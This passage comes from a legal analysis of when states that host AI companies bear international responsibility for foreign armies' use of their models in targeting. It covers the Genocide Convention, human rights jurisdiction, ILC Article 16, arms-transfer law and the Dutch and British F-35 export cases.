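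A stricter reading relies on the rest of the sentence, where the Court referred to links between the *authorities* of the state and the main actors. A private subscription links a company to its customer. The customer may also have other suppliers. On this reading, a government that has no dealings with the army does not gain influence over it just because a company on its territory sells the army software.

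The stricter reading is plausible for influence, but the duty still applies. Influence determines how much a state must do, and the state must then use the means reasonably available to it. An order to a company at home is such a means, and usually an easy one, but it would have to be capable of helping. It might hinder a genocide if it cut off a service that an army uses to locate its victims, but would achieve very little if the service drafts the army's press releases.

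The Myanmar case involved Facebook, an American product with many civilian uses. In a section of its judgment, the Court examined the Myanmar military's Facebook network as part of the evidence on hate speech. Facebook removed the commander-in-chief's account in August 2018, a year after the worst killings. The Gambia sued only Myanmar, so the Court had no reason to consider whether the United States, as Facebook's home state, should have made the company act earlier.

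The Council on Foreign Relations' *With Genocide Ruling, Justice Finally Descends Upon Myanmar and the Rohingya* (2026) recalls that the US State Department found in 2022 that genocide had taken place in Myanmar. Suppose that an American provider had then given Myanmar's army hosted access to a model, and that the army had used it to plan new attacks on Rohingya villages. The US government could not have denied knowing the risk, and it could have ordered the provider to stop the service. If it did nothing and genocide followed, it would have had very little defence. If the army had instead downloaded Llama, Meta could not have withdrawn the model, and the government's duty would have been limited to applying whatever other pressure it could.

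American influence over Israel rests on weapons, money and diplomatic support, and control over Microsoft and OpenAI adds little to it. If a court found that the duty to prevent genocide applied to the United States over Gaza, the AI services would be one of many means of influence to consider. Control over a company would matter more for a state with few other ties to the foreign army, such as one that only hosts the servers.

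No such claim against the United States or China is likely to reach the ICJ. Both joined the Genocide Convention with reservations that keep disputes out of the Court unless they consent. The United States has also resisted the idea that the duty to prevent requires action abroad. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Senate in 2004 that genocide had taken place in Darfur, Sudan, but added that the finding required no new action.

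### General Comment 36 on the right to life

Most unlawful attacks are not genocide, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 protects the right to life in war as well as in peace. In General Comment 36 (2018), the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, wrote that lethal force complying with IHL does not generally violate this right. The Covenant therefore adds little to the rules on attack for the user state. It matters here because of what the Committee expects of other states.

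The Committee wrote that a state must take measures over activities on its territory, expressly including those of companies based there, that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the lives of people elsewhere. It also wrote that states which sell or buy weapons, or develop new ones, must always consider the effect on the right to life. The passage on weapons concerns what states do, so a private sale of a general-purpose model fits better under the passage on companies, which applies whether or not the product is a weapon.

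Two of the Committee's decisions show how it uses such language. One concerned a boat carrying migrants that sank in the Mediterranean in October 2013, killing more than 200 people. The Committee found that those on board had been subject to Italy's jurisdiction, although they were in international waters, because Italy had received their distress calls and its decisions affected them directly and foreseeably. Several members dissented. The other was on a complaint against Canada over two companies registered in Quebec that had built housing in an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. In 2017 the Committee accepted that a state may have to prevent its companies from impairing rights abroad, but it rejected the complaint because the villagers who brought it had not sufficiently shown how Canada's duties, the companies' conduct and the harm were connected.

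The word "direct" is the main obstacle to applying this to a model. Once investigators have documented repeated unlawful strikes by a unit that uses a hosted model to find targets, further deaths are reasonably foreseeable. But it is doubtful that the company's service has a *direct* impact on those deaths, because foreign officers choose the targets. A lawyer for the victims could answer that the Committee demanded that states selling weapons consider the right to life, even though a foreign buyer also decides whom to shoot. However, a duty to consider an effect is weaker than a duty to prevent it. The link to any deaths is even less direct for an open-weight release, which has no known recipient.

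The Human Rights Committee's general comments do not bind states, but the ICJ said in 2010 that it should give the Committee's interpretations "great weight". General Comment 36 therefore supports a serious legal argument but does not settle the law.

### The European Court's narrower view of jurisdiction

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state must secure the Convention's rights for everyone within its jurisdiction, which the European Court of Human Rights treats as mainly territorial. The main exceptions are places abroad that the state effectively controls and people over whom its agents have power. In Banković (2001), the Court rejected a case about a NATO air strike on a television station in Belgrade because the bombing had not brought the victims within the attacking states' jurisdiction.

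The Court has since become more willing to hold states to account for their own attacks. In July 2025 it found that Russia's attacks across Ukraine, including those on places Russia did not occupy, came within Russia's jurisdiction. This does not help a claimant against a home state, because the home state has not carried out any attack itself.

*Duarte Agostinho*, a climate case the Court decided in April 2024, is closer. Six young people in Portugal complained about the greenhouse gas emissions of Portugal and 32 other countries. They argued that these countries controlled the sources of the emissions and so controlled the applicants' enjoyment of their rights. The Court dismissed the claims against the other 32 for lack of jurisdiction. It thought a test based on effects would make states answerable to people almost anywhere in the world, with no foreseeable limit. A family bombed with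 the help of a French company's model would face the same objection in a case against France.

An older case has even closer facts. Rasheed Tugar, an Iraqi mine clearer, was injured by an Italian-made mine that a company had sold to Iraq, and complained that Italy had failed to regulate the arms trade properly. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases for the Court, rejected his complaint in 1995. It reasoned that the direct and decisive cause of the injury was Iraq's use of the mine, not its supply, even if Italy had regulated that supply badly. It is harder to argue that supplying a transcription service directly causes an injury than that supplying a landmine does.

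The Committee bases the duty on the state's power over the company, whereas the Strasbourg court looks to its power over the victim. An AI company's home state plainly has power over the company but almost never over the victim. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took the same approach as the Committee in a 2017 opinion on cross-border environmental damage, and the Strasbourg court declined to follow it in *Duarte Agostinho*. The Committee's approach better reflects where a government can act, but the Strasbourg court's sets a clear limit, without which the duty might extend to almost every export.

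### Which states each treaty binds

Neither leading home state accepts the Committee's approach. The Covenant obliges each state to respect and ensure the rights of people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States reads "and" literally, so that a person must meet both conditions, and repeated this position in its 2017 comments on a draft of General Comment 36. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, had argued in 2010 that the duty to *respect* rights can apply abroad where the United States has effective control. But even he limited the duty to *ensure* rights to people on American territory, and a duty to regulate companies would have to come from the duty to ensure. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it.

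European states are more exposed to complaints from individuals. France, home of the model developer Mistral, and the Netherlands, where Microsoft stored Israeli defence ministry data, have both joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and allow individuals to complain to the UN Human Rights Committee. Relatives of someone killed abroad could therefore bring a claim to the Committee that the European Court of Human Rights would probably refuse to hear. They would usually have to try the national courts first, and the Committee's conclusions would not bind the government.

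The Genocide Convention binds all four of these states, and applying it does not require such an argument about jurisdiction. It gives a government a strong duty towards victims abroad, including victims of another state's forces, in the rare case where the government has credible warnings of genocide and a company on its territory is serving the perpetrators. The Convention does not cover an army that repeatedly kills civilians through careless targeting without intending to destroy a group, however many people die. Victims of those attacks could invoke the right to life instead. The Committee's reasoning supports such a claim, the Strasbourg court's reasoning mostly excludes it, and the United States rejects it outright.

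## Aid or assistance by the state itself

A government that merely fails to stop a company from supplying a foreign army can be responsible only under a duty of prevention. If its officials license, fund or arrange the supply, a claimant can also argue that the state itself helped another state break the law. The ICJ distinguished these two wrongs in its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide. A state can breach the duty to prevent genocide by doing nothing, but it is complicit only if it takes positive action to support the crime, with full knowledge of the facts. The court cleared Serbia of complicity because there was no conclusive proof that its authorities knew, while they were supplying the Bosnian Serbs, that genocide was about to happen or had begun.

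The general rule on such help is Article 16 of the International Law Commission's Articles, which the Court, in the same judgment, described as customary law. It covers help with any wrongful act, including a breach of the IHL rules on attacks. The user state remains responsible for the attack, and the helping state is responsible for its help.

### What Article 16 requires

A state is responsible for aiding or assisting another state's wrongful act if it does so "with knowledge of the circumstances" of the act and the act would also be wrongful if the assisting state committed it. Under the Commission's commentary, the help must also be clearly linked to the act.

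Aid or assistance can take almost any form. The Commission mentions paying for the wrongful activity and providing an essential facility. In 1986 Libya accused Britain of sharing responsibility for an American air raid on Tripoli because some of the aircraft had flown from British bases. Britain replied that the raid was lawful self-defence. It did not argue that lending an airfield was too minor to count as aid. Computing power or a model could also be aid if the state supplied it or helped to supply it.

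The required link between the aid and the wrongful act exists only if the aid made the act easier and the act took place. A government that recklessly finances a targeting system for a brutal army does not breach Article 16 if the army never uses the system unlawfully.

The state must have known the facts. In its commentary on a neighbouring article about coercion, the Commission explained that "circumstances" means the factual situation, not a government's opinion of its legality. If American officials knew that an army was bombing houses without checking who was inside, they could not rely on their lawyers' belief that this was lawful.

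Under the last condition, a state is not responsible for helping to breach obligations it never accepted. Suppose a user state has joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions and drops cluster bombs on a military target that an American model helped to find. The United States has not joined that treaty, so it would not be responsible under Article 16 for helping to breach it. The condition rarely rules out responsibility for helping to breach the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, because the core of those rules binds both the United States and China.

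### Knowledge or intent

Article 16 requires only knowledge, but the Commission wrote in its commentary that a state is not responsible unless the relevant officials *intended* their help to facilitate the wrongful conduct. Lawyers have argued about the difference ever since.

The argument for requiring intent is that governments constantly give one another money, weapons, training and intelligence, and the Commission did not want every donor to bear the risk that the recipient would misuse the aid. Nolte and Aust, two German international lawyers who studied the help American allies gave in the "war on terror", favour the stricter test for a similar reason. The US government adopted it in a December 2016 report on its use of military force, which says the supporting state must both know that the recipient will use the assistance unlawfully and intend it to do so. A home state would almost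 never meet this test over an AI model, because governments promote software exports for money and influence, not to help foreign militaries break the law.

One argument for requiring only knowledge is that the text of the Articles, which the UN General Assembly took note of in 2001, does not mention intent. Another is that a strict intent test would let a government supply an army it knew to be massacring civilians, as long as its own motive was commercial. The *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2023), a scholarly proposal, departs furthest from an intent test. Its Principle 6 would hold a helper responsible if it "knew or should have known" the circumstances.

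Moynihan (2016), in a paper for Chatham House, a London research institute, argues that a state can satisfy the intent requirement if it knows, or is virtually certain, that the recipient will use its help unlawfully, whatever it hopes will happen. She adds that a government cannot plead ignorance if it deliberately avoids finding out despite credible evidence of illegality. This middle position is the most convincing reading, because it gives the Commission's commentary some effect without making motive a complete defence. A "should have known" standard is harder to fit into the text of Article 16, since it would turn a ban on knowing help into a general duty to investigate.

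Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* applies these rules to AI in the most detail. She calls a state's responsibility in connection with the conduct of others "derived" responsibility. The state is responsible for breaching its own obligations concerning another state's or company's act, not for the act itself. She holds that Article 16 requires actual knowledge, while constructive knowledge (what a state should have known) is enough for the duty to ensure respect for IHL under Common Article 1. If both rules apply, an official who never looked into a buyer's conduct might therefore put the state in breach of Common Article 1 but not of Article 16.

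The dispute over intent matters in the case of the war in Gaza. Zigane argues in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* that American aid to Israel seems to meet all the conditions of Article 16. Washington has been informed of Israeli violations, including through the use of AI, by UN reports, and its policy is to facilitate Israel's military operations. The argument about knowledge is strong for aid given after those reports appeared. The argument about intent is weaker, because a government can support an ally's war without meaning to support its unlawful attacks. Moynihan's test makes that distinction harder to maintain as evidence of such attacks accumulates. Zigane's argument also concerns American aid in general, and does not establish that a commercial sale by Microsoft or OpenAI was aid from the US government.

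### Whether a translation is too remote

The Commission wrote in its commentary that help is enough if it "contributed significantly" to the wrongful act, even if it was not essential. A few paragraphs later, it treated help that was only incidental and contributed to a minor degree mainly as a reason to limit compensation. The threshold is therefore uncertain, but few lawyers would accept that a trivial contribution is enough.

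A home state could object that a translating or summarising model never reaches the threshold for assistance. The model only turns the army's own recordings into text, and analysts, officers and a pilot or drone operator all come between that text and the attack. The state's role is even more remote, because it helped the company that served the army. The objector might add that if translation counts as assistance, so does supplying electricity or office furniture.

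But information can contribute to an attack as directly as a weapon does. Moynihan's examples of disputed assistance include other states' alleged help with American drone strikes in Yemen and Pakistan. A phone number or a location may be the most useful thing an ally can provide for such a strike. A model differs from an ally's tip because it processes intelligence the army already has, but that difference matters less if the army could not have understood the intelligence without the model.

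Unlike electricity or chairs, a model's output can affect whom an army attacks. Whether the model's contribution was significant should depend on how its output affected that decision. One translated call added little if analysts also had the location from a drone camera, an informant and a captured map, but a transcript contributed significantly if it was the only reason to bomb a house. A summary can also be decisive because of what it omits, such as a remark that a family has moved into the building.

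This test is harder to apply when a service is used at scale. An army with thousands of intercepted calls and forty linguists can listen to only a few, so a translation service may allow it to find far more targets than it could otherwise. Investigators might then be able to show that the service contributed significantly to a campaign, but not which strikes depended on it. The Associated Press findings on Israel illustrate the problem, since the officers described machine translation as part of the targeting process but no record connects a named model to a named strike. Article 16 requires a link to a wrongful act, so a claimant would need to prove at least that the service assisted a practice of unlawful attacks.

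### From silence to joint operation

The other half of the test concerns what the government did. If a company needs no permission and gets no official help to sell hosted access to a foreign army, its government's silence is not aid, no matter how much officials know. The same is true when a company publishes weights without asking anyone.

A general licence allows a whole class of exports without a decision on each one. The United States has a similar arrangement for chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (US Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts chips for companies headquartered in the United States if certain reporting requirements are met. An official who writes such an exemption has acted, but has not considered a particular army and will rarely know of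 its unlawful attacks. Later reports could give the government that knowledge before it renews the exemption.

A specific licence names the buyer and usually the purpose. Neutrality law probably does not treat a licence alone as supply by the state, but Article 16 also covers help other than supply. The Commission cites West Germany's apparent acceptance in 1958 that a state commits a wrong if it lets another state use its territory for an unlawful attack. A licence is a weaker form of permission, because the product belongs to a company, not the state. But if the company cannot lawfully sell without a licence, the official who grants it makes the sale possible. A specific licence is therefore probably aid, and the application file may show what the official knew.

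In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips and data to models and applications. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to offer such packages to foreign governments and private buyers, and listed defence among the possible uses. For chosen packages, the government may provide introductions to foreign officials, priority in licence reviews and referrals for federal financing. Applicants could say whether they wanted loans, credit guarantees or equity investment. Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

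In November 2026 the department named the first 33 groups. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft, lead them, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026). The government now calls the scheme the American SI Exports Program, with SI short for "Super Intelligence". Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that a second phase was to open on 30 November for companies that want support for a single deal.

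Putting a package on the government's list is not aid to an unlawful attack. A group could apply without naming a buyer, and the call acknowledged that applicants might not yet know who would use their products. The call also did not guarantee a licence or financing. The Commission generally regards encouragement without concrete support as insufficient, so an ambassador does not trigger Article 16 by praising an American model to a defence minister. A federal loan for that ministry's contract would be different, because the Commission lists financing as an example of aid and the officials who approved the loan would normally know who the customer was. The department considers end uses and end users when it assesses a package's "national security posture", but the published criteria do not mention a buyer's record of compliance with IHL.

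Government promotion could also matter for open-weight models. The program accepts packages built on them if an eligible company provides services such as deployment, fine-tuning, security and support. A foreign army might have downloaded the same weights for free, but the package would add skilled work that makes them useful. If the US government financed that work for a targeting unit, it could not dismiss its contribution because the weights were already public.

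*It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urges the government to use the program as economic statecraft and not just to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The paper's argument is about policy, but it also has legal implications. Federal support contributes little to a sale that would have happened without it, but when that support makes a sale possible, there is a stronger argument that the government assisted in whatever the buyer did with the product.

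It is much easier to show that a state helped when governments arrange the supply between themselves. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028, with 100,000 for Qatar's national AI company and the rest for American-run data centres there. Recipients must meet security requirements and check their customers, and American officials will monitor compliance. The deal concerns chips, and nothing in the announcement connects it to an unlawful attack. A similar agreement to supply an army at war with a hosted model would plainly be aid, and the monitoring could provide evidence of what Washington knew. Under Moynihan's point about deliberate ignorance, a government would not benefit from choosing not to monitor.

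In a joint operation, the home state's own forces help run the system. Boutin gives the example of a state that uses AI to suggest targets to a coalition partner, on the understanding that the partner will verify them. If the partner attacks without adequate human approval, the supporting state can become responsible once it learns of this, for instance because targeting mistakes keep recurring. In another of her examples, coalition members keep letting a partner use a system after they learn that its results are biased. Sustained support fits Article 16 more easily than mere acquiescence, which looks more like a failure to prevent. If the home state's officers help plan or decide on the attack, they must also take precautions themselves, and a claimant may not need Article 16.

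Boutin also applies her analysis to exports such as weapons, target-acquisition software and surveillance tools. These are easier cases than a general-purpose model because the product's function gives the exporting government some idea of how it will be used. With a translation model, the government has to learn nearly all of this from the buyer, the contract and investigators' findings.

### A mistranslated call

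In an invented case, an air force at war rents an American model to translate intercepted calls, and the US government finances the contract. In one call, a caterer tells his brother that he will bring six gas bottles to the village hall by evening. The word for a gas bottle in the local dialect can also mean a rocket, and the model translates it as "rockets". The air force's rules require a linguist to listen to the recording before any strike, but the targeting unit has stopped following this rule to save time. An officer relies on the transcript alone to approve a strike, which kills eleven wedding guests.

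The user state has probably breached its duty to take precautions, because a linguist could feasibly have checked the recording. If a competent linguist had listened and made the same mistake, and the officer had done everything else feasible, the attack might have been lawful. There would then have been no wrongful act for the United States to assist.

An American official who knew that the unit had stopped checking the transcripts and was bombing people based on them, and who continued to finance the service, would have known the circumstances that made the attacks wrongful. The official would not have needed to know about the caterer, or that the model confused the two words. Knowing only that the model sometimes mistranslated the dialect would not have been enough, because an army can lawfully use an imperfect translator if it checks the results.

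The intent test would still be difficult to meet. No US official wanted the air force to attack a wedding, and it is odd to say that someone intended another person's mistake. Under the stricter reading, the United States would probably not be responsible unless its officials meant to help the unit attack without verification. On Moynihan's reading, it would be enough if they were virtually certain that the unit would keep doing so with American help.

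The state must also have known of the practice when it gave the aid. If the government made its only payment in January and first learnt of the practice in June, a strike in July would not make the January payment knowing assistance. A second payment at the end of June could meet the test. If officials had only issued a licence and then left it in force, the claimant would have to argue that failing to revoke it was assistance, even though the ICJ required positive action in the genocide case. The claimant would have a better claim under the duties of prevention.

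As with the duty to prevent genocide, the United States would not necessarily owe full compensation for the deaths if it breached Article 16. It would owe none for the attack itself if the unit would clearly have bombed the hall anyway, for instance after getting the same mistranslation from a freely downloaded model.

### Serious breaches and Article 41

Articles 40 and 41 add duties when a state grossly or systematically breaches a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot agree to set it aside. The Commission's 2022 list of these norms includes the basic rules of IHL, the bans on aggression, genocide and apartheid, and the right of self-determination. A sustained policy of attacking civilians would trigger the added duties, though a single attack on a wedding after a careless mistake would hardly qualify.

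Article 41 requires all states to cooperate by lawful means to end the breach. They must not recognise the resulting situation as lawful or give aid or assistance in maintaining it. The ban on aid does not mention knowledge, because the Commission thought it hardly conceivable that a government would fail to notice a breach this serious. A home state could therefore find it harder to plead ignorance than under Article 16. But the ban concerns the situation a breach has created, so it fits an unlawful occupation or annexation better than a series of air strikes.

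In its July 2024 opinion, the ICJ found Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory unlawful. It said that other states must not help to maintain the situation and must take steps to prevent trade or investment relations that do. A private contract for a model that processes mass surveillance data in the West Bank could be such a relation, even if the model never contributed to an air strike. The opinion is not binding, and a government could still dispute whether a particular service helps to maintain the occupation or only serves an army that is there.

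## Arms transfer law: whether a model can count as an arm

Under Article 16, a claimant must show that officials knew the circumstances of an unlawful attack that took place. Arms transfer law applies earlier and on weaker evidence. Before authorising an export, a government must assess the risk that the recipient will misuse the item, and refuse if the risk is too high. This would suit AI models, since investigators can rarely connect a model to a particular strike. But these duties apply only to items that count as arms, and states wrote most of the definitions with hardware in mind.

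The main treaty is *The Arms Trade Treaty* (United Nations, 2013), which entered into force in December 2014. Its parties include France, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, and China joined in 2020. The United States signed in 2013 but never ratified, and in 2019 it notified the UN that it did not intend to become a party and had no legal obligations arising from its signature. Israel has also signed without ratifying, while Russia and India have done neither. The treaty therefore binds China, the home state of Qwen, but not the United States, the home state of GPT, Claude and Llama.

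### Tanks, ammunition and parts

Article 2 of the Arms Trade Treaty applies it to eight categories of conventional arms: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery systems, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. A general-purpose model is none of these. An argument for including it would have to rest on the treaty's purpose, which is partly to reduce human suffering, and on the growing share of military work that software does. A treaty's purpose can help to interpret an unclear word, but it can't add a category to the list.

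Article 3 also covers the ammunition that these arms fire, launch or deliver. A guided missile may contain software that recognises its target, but that software is not launched on its own.

Article 4 is more likely to cover a model. It applies to parts and components if the export is "in a form that provides the capability to assemble" one of the eight types of arm. Engineers call software a component, and a modern combat aircraft cannot fly without it. If a company ships a kit for an armed drone with the targeting program on a memory card, it would be artificial to assess the airframe and ignore the card. But "assemble" usually refers to physical parts, and the treaty's operative articles mention neither software nor technology. In July 2011 the chairman of the negotiations circulated a draft that covered technology for developing, making or maintaining arms, so the omission was probably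 deliberate.

The answer is easiest for software already inside a covered weapon. A government that licenses the export of an armed drone must assess the drone together with its software, because the drone is an arm even though the model inside it is not. If the target-recognition model often mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles, that increases the risk of unlawful attacks and belongs in the assessment.

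An update that the manufacturer sends later is harder to classify. The buyer already has a complete drone, so on a strict reading the update does not help the buyer assemble anything. Under that reading, an exporter could deliver a drone with a harmless camera program and send the targeting program a month later, outside the treaty. A court could prevent this by treating the two deliveries as a single export, at least if the parties had planned both from the start.

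A model that a company has fine-tuned for choosing targets is closer to a weapon in function, but it will usually run on ordinary servers. It helps officers decide where to send aircraft, but it is not part of any aircraft or tank. Gospel and Lavender, the Israeli military's own targeting systems, would fall outside the treaty for the same reason if Israel were a party and exported them as separate programs. This gap affects military AI in general, including systems with no civilian use.

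States may fill this gap in their national law. Article 5 requires each party to keep a national control list and encourages it to apply the treaty "to the broadest range of conventional arms". A government that put targeting software on its list would have to follow its own law. It still would not owe the other parties a treaty duty over the software, because the prohibitions in Article 6 and the risk assessment in Article 7 cover only items under Articles 2, 3 and 4. Article 5's encouragement is also limited to arms, so it is a poor fit for a general-purpose model that people use mostly for everyday tasks such as writing emails.

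### When a government must refuse

Article 6(3) prohibits a state from authorising a transfer if it knows at the time that the recipient would use the items for genocide, crimes against humanity, grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, attacks directed against civilians or civilian objects, or other war crimes under treaties the exporting state has joined. No security benefit can outweigh this prohibition. But the article covers crimes, and a careless failure to verify a target is usually not one. The wedding strike in the invented case would therefore probably fall outside it, even if officials had known that the unit no longer checked its transcripts.

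Article 6(2) also forbids transfers that would violate the state's obligations under other treaties. Claimants use it to invoke Common Article 1 or the Genocide Convention in arms disputes, although this only helps if those treaties themselves restrict exports.

If Article 6 does not forbid an export, Article 7 requires the government to assess its risks. The government must consider whether the recipient could use the items to commit or facilitate a serious violation of IHL or human rights law, and whether any measures would reduce that risk. It must refuse the export if an "overriding risk" remains, but the treaty does not define "overriding". The assessment also covers whether the arms would contribute to peace and security or undermine them, so some governments may think they can approve a dangerous export if its benefits are large enough. New Zealand declared when it joined that it would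 interpret "overriding risk" as a substantial risk, which leaves less room for weighing benefits against risks in this way.

If a model ever counted as an arm, the word "facilitate" would be important, because a translation service can make an unlawful bombing easier without carrying it out. An official applying Article 7 could refuse the export based on a pattern of attacks and a credible account of what the service did for the targeting unit. The official would not have to trace a particular transcript to a particular strike, as a claimant under Article 16 might.

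### The EU's list includes software

The European Union's 2008 Common Position on arms exports binds all member states and covers more items. They must apply its criteria to every licence application for items on the Common Military List. The list includes technology and software, such as software specially designed or modified to operate listed military equipment, and software specially designed for military command, communications, control and intelligence. According to the Council of the EU's *User's Guide to Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2025), which advises licensing officials, export licences include those for "any intangible transfers of software and technology", for instance by electronic media, so the rules still apply when a company sends listed software over the internet.

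Llama 2, as Meta published it, was not specially designed for any military purpose. A version that a European company had trained on thousands of past targeting decisions for a foreign general staff very probably would be, and the company would then need a licence to send it abroad. Many products fall between these two. A company may adapt its ordinary model to run on a classified network, but that change alone does not make it military software. A company may also teach its model military abbreviations so that it makes fewer mistakes in memos. This case is harder, and the answer should depend on whether the company designed the new version for intelligence work or for the army's paperwork.

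Hosted access creates a further difficulty, because the foreign army receives the model's answers while the software stays where it is. The list was clearly not written for that arrangement, so a government that wanted to regulate hosted access would be wise to pass a law that explicitly covers it.

If an item needs a licence, the Common Position's test is stricter than the one in Article 7 of the treaty. Under the second of its eight criteria, a member state must refuse the licence if there is a "clear risk" that the recipient might use the item to commit or facilitate serious violations of IHL. The criterion does not require the risk to be "overriding" or provide for weighing it against benefits to security. The criteria also apply to dual-use goods if there are serious grounds for believing that the buyer is a foreign army, but these goods must also be on a list.

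### The Dutch warehouse

The cases that best show how these rules work for a widely supplied product concern spare parts for the F-35, a combat aircraft that eight countries, led by the United States, produce and maintain together. Israel flies the F-35 as a customer of the programme and gets parts from the shared supply system. A part may go to any of a dozen or more air forces, most of which have given the supplying state no cause for concern.

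A warehouse at Woensdrecht in the Netherlands stores American parts and delivers them to several of these countries. In 2016 the Dutch trade minister issued General Licence NL009, which has no expiry date and allowed deliveries to Israel without a separate application for each. After Israel went to war in Gaza in October 2023, the minister considered whether there were foreign policy or security reasons to stop the deliveries and decided there were none. Three campaigning organisations, Oxfam Novib, Pax and The Rights Forum, went to court and lost at first instance.

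On 12 February 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal ordered the government to stop the exports. It found a clear risk that Israel would use the aircraft for serious violations. JURIST's *Netherlands appeals court orders stop to the export of fighter jet parts* (2024) quotes the court's reasoning that Israel "does not take sufficient account" of what its attacks do to civilians. The minister complied by excluding Israel as a final destination under the licence.

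The order did not cover the whole supply chain. Ministers told the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that it applied to American parts going from Woensdrecht to Israel, not to Dutch-made parts going to other F-35 countries. About seven months after the ruling, the MP Sarah Dobbe complained in a Tweede Kamer debate that nobody could rule out exported parts reaching Israel through the United States. The government used the same weakness as a defence, arguing that a Dutch ban was meaningless because the Americans would deliver the parts anyway, according to WorldECR's *Dutch Supreme Court orders government to reassess ban on F-35 parts* (2025). That is a reasonable point about how much the ban could achieve, but the clear-risk test concerns what the recipient might do with the goods and has no exception for goods that someone else would supply.

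On 3 October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court overturned the order. The Arms Trade Treaty and the Common Position both "encourage" states to reassess a licence when new information becomes available, and the judges held that this wording creates no duty to reassess. But the court's English summary, *Minister must perform reassessment of licence to export F-35 parts to Israel* (2025), adds that ministers who choose to reassess must apply the mandatory criteria and may no longer allow the use of the licence if they find a clear risk of serious violations. The government accepted in a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025) that wider foreign-policy interests have no place in such a reassessment.

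*Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts* (Pijnenburg, Tjepkema and Smeulders, 2025) contrasts this with the opinion of the Procurator General, the court's independent adviser. He had concluded that the treaty, the Common Position and Common Article 1 did oblige the state to reassess the licence if information emerged about a clear risk. The judges have the better reading of the two arms instruments, because the negotiators wrote "shall" in most of Article 7 but "is encouraged" in the paragraph on reassessment. The result is still uncomfortable, because a minister who ignores every report about a recipient's conduct can leave an old licence in force, while a more conscientious one who reopens the file has to act on what it shows. Under the Council of the EU's guidance, however, other treaty obligations or national law may make a reassessment mandatory,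 and the duty to prevent genocide is the most obvious candidate.

An open-ended licence makes this problem worse. Article 6(3) depends on what the state knew when it authorised the transfer, which for NL009 was in 2016. Article 7(5) requires authorisations to be "detailed", which is hard to reconcile with permission for unlimited future deliveries. *De Hoge Raad over de F-35-uitvoer naar Israël*, a Dutch journal article on the judgment, identifies the legal validity of general licences in multinational defence projects as a fundamental question. A government that licensed a military model could avoid much of the difficulty with a licence that expired every year, because each renewal would be a new authorisation requiring the full assessment.

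The Supreme Court also thought that the appeal judges should not have assessed the risk themselves. Courts must review decisions on security and foreign policy with great restraint, partly because the government may rely on secret information, so the Supreme Court gave the minister six weeks to reassess the risk. It accepted that the three organisations could rely on the export rules, because those rules are partly meant to protect civilians from unlawful attacks. This is useful for future claimants, since the people most affected by an export rarely live in the exporting country and can seldom sue there on their own.

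Seven days after the judgment, a ceasefire began in Gaza. In a letter of 14 November, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025), the ministers wrote that a month was too short to judge whether it would last. They kept Israel excluded from the licence and announced another reassessment within six months. *Verslag Raad Buitenlandse Zaken Handel van 22 mei 2026* (2026), a government report to parliament, records that the reassessment in mid-May 2026 had the same outcome and that another would follow within six months. The government refused to release the November assessment, so the public does not know how the ministers weighed the evidence for continuing the exclusion. It told the Tweede Kamer (2025) that the assessment contained sensitive information that could damage the country's relations with other states.

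Dutch judges were no more willing to intervene in a broader case. On 6 November 2025 the Hague Court of Appeal rejected a demand by Palestinian and Dutch organisations for a general ban on exports of arms and dual-use goods to Israel, and left the choice of measures largely to the government. The claimants in the F-35 case could challenge one licence for one product. Judges have much less to test when claimants seek a general ban, and a claim against a state for tolerating general-purpose models as a whole would have the same weakness.

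### The British carve-out

The British government allowed some exports that could reach Israel even though the Foreign Secretary had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with IHL, and that there was a clear risk of the kind that requires refusal under the British licensing criteria. On 2 September 2024 the business and trade secretary suspended licences for items that Israeli forces might use in Gaza, but the suspension did not cover British components for the F-35's Global Spares Pool, which supplies Israel as well as other F-35 users. The Defence Secretary had advised that Britain could not stop supplying Israel without disrupting the whole programme, and that even a brief disruption would have "a profound impact on international peace and security".

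Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged this exception, known as the F-35 carve-out. On 30 June 2025, after a four-day hearing, the High Court refused it permission to bring the claim. In its judgment of 12 November, *Al-Haq, R (on the application of) v Secretary Of State for Business* (2025), the Court of Appeal set out the High Court's reasons and refused permission to appeal.

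British courts do not normally apply a treaty unless Parliament has made it part of domestic law. Al-Haq argued that the court could still consider the Arms Trade Treaty, because the first of the licensing criteria rules out any licence inconsistent with it. The High Court held that the minister had deliberately departed from the criteria for an exceptional case, as they allowed him to do, so his view that the exports were consistent with the treaty did not give the court a basis to rule on it. The Court of Appeal treated the conclusion that he had departed from the criteria as a finding of fact that it had no reason to disturb, which was enough to defeat most of the appeal.

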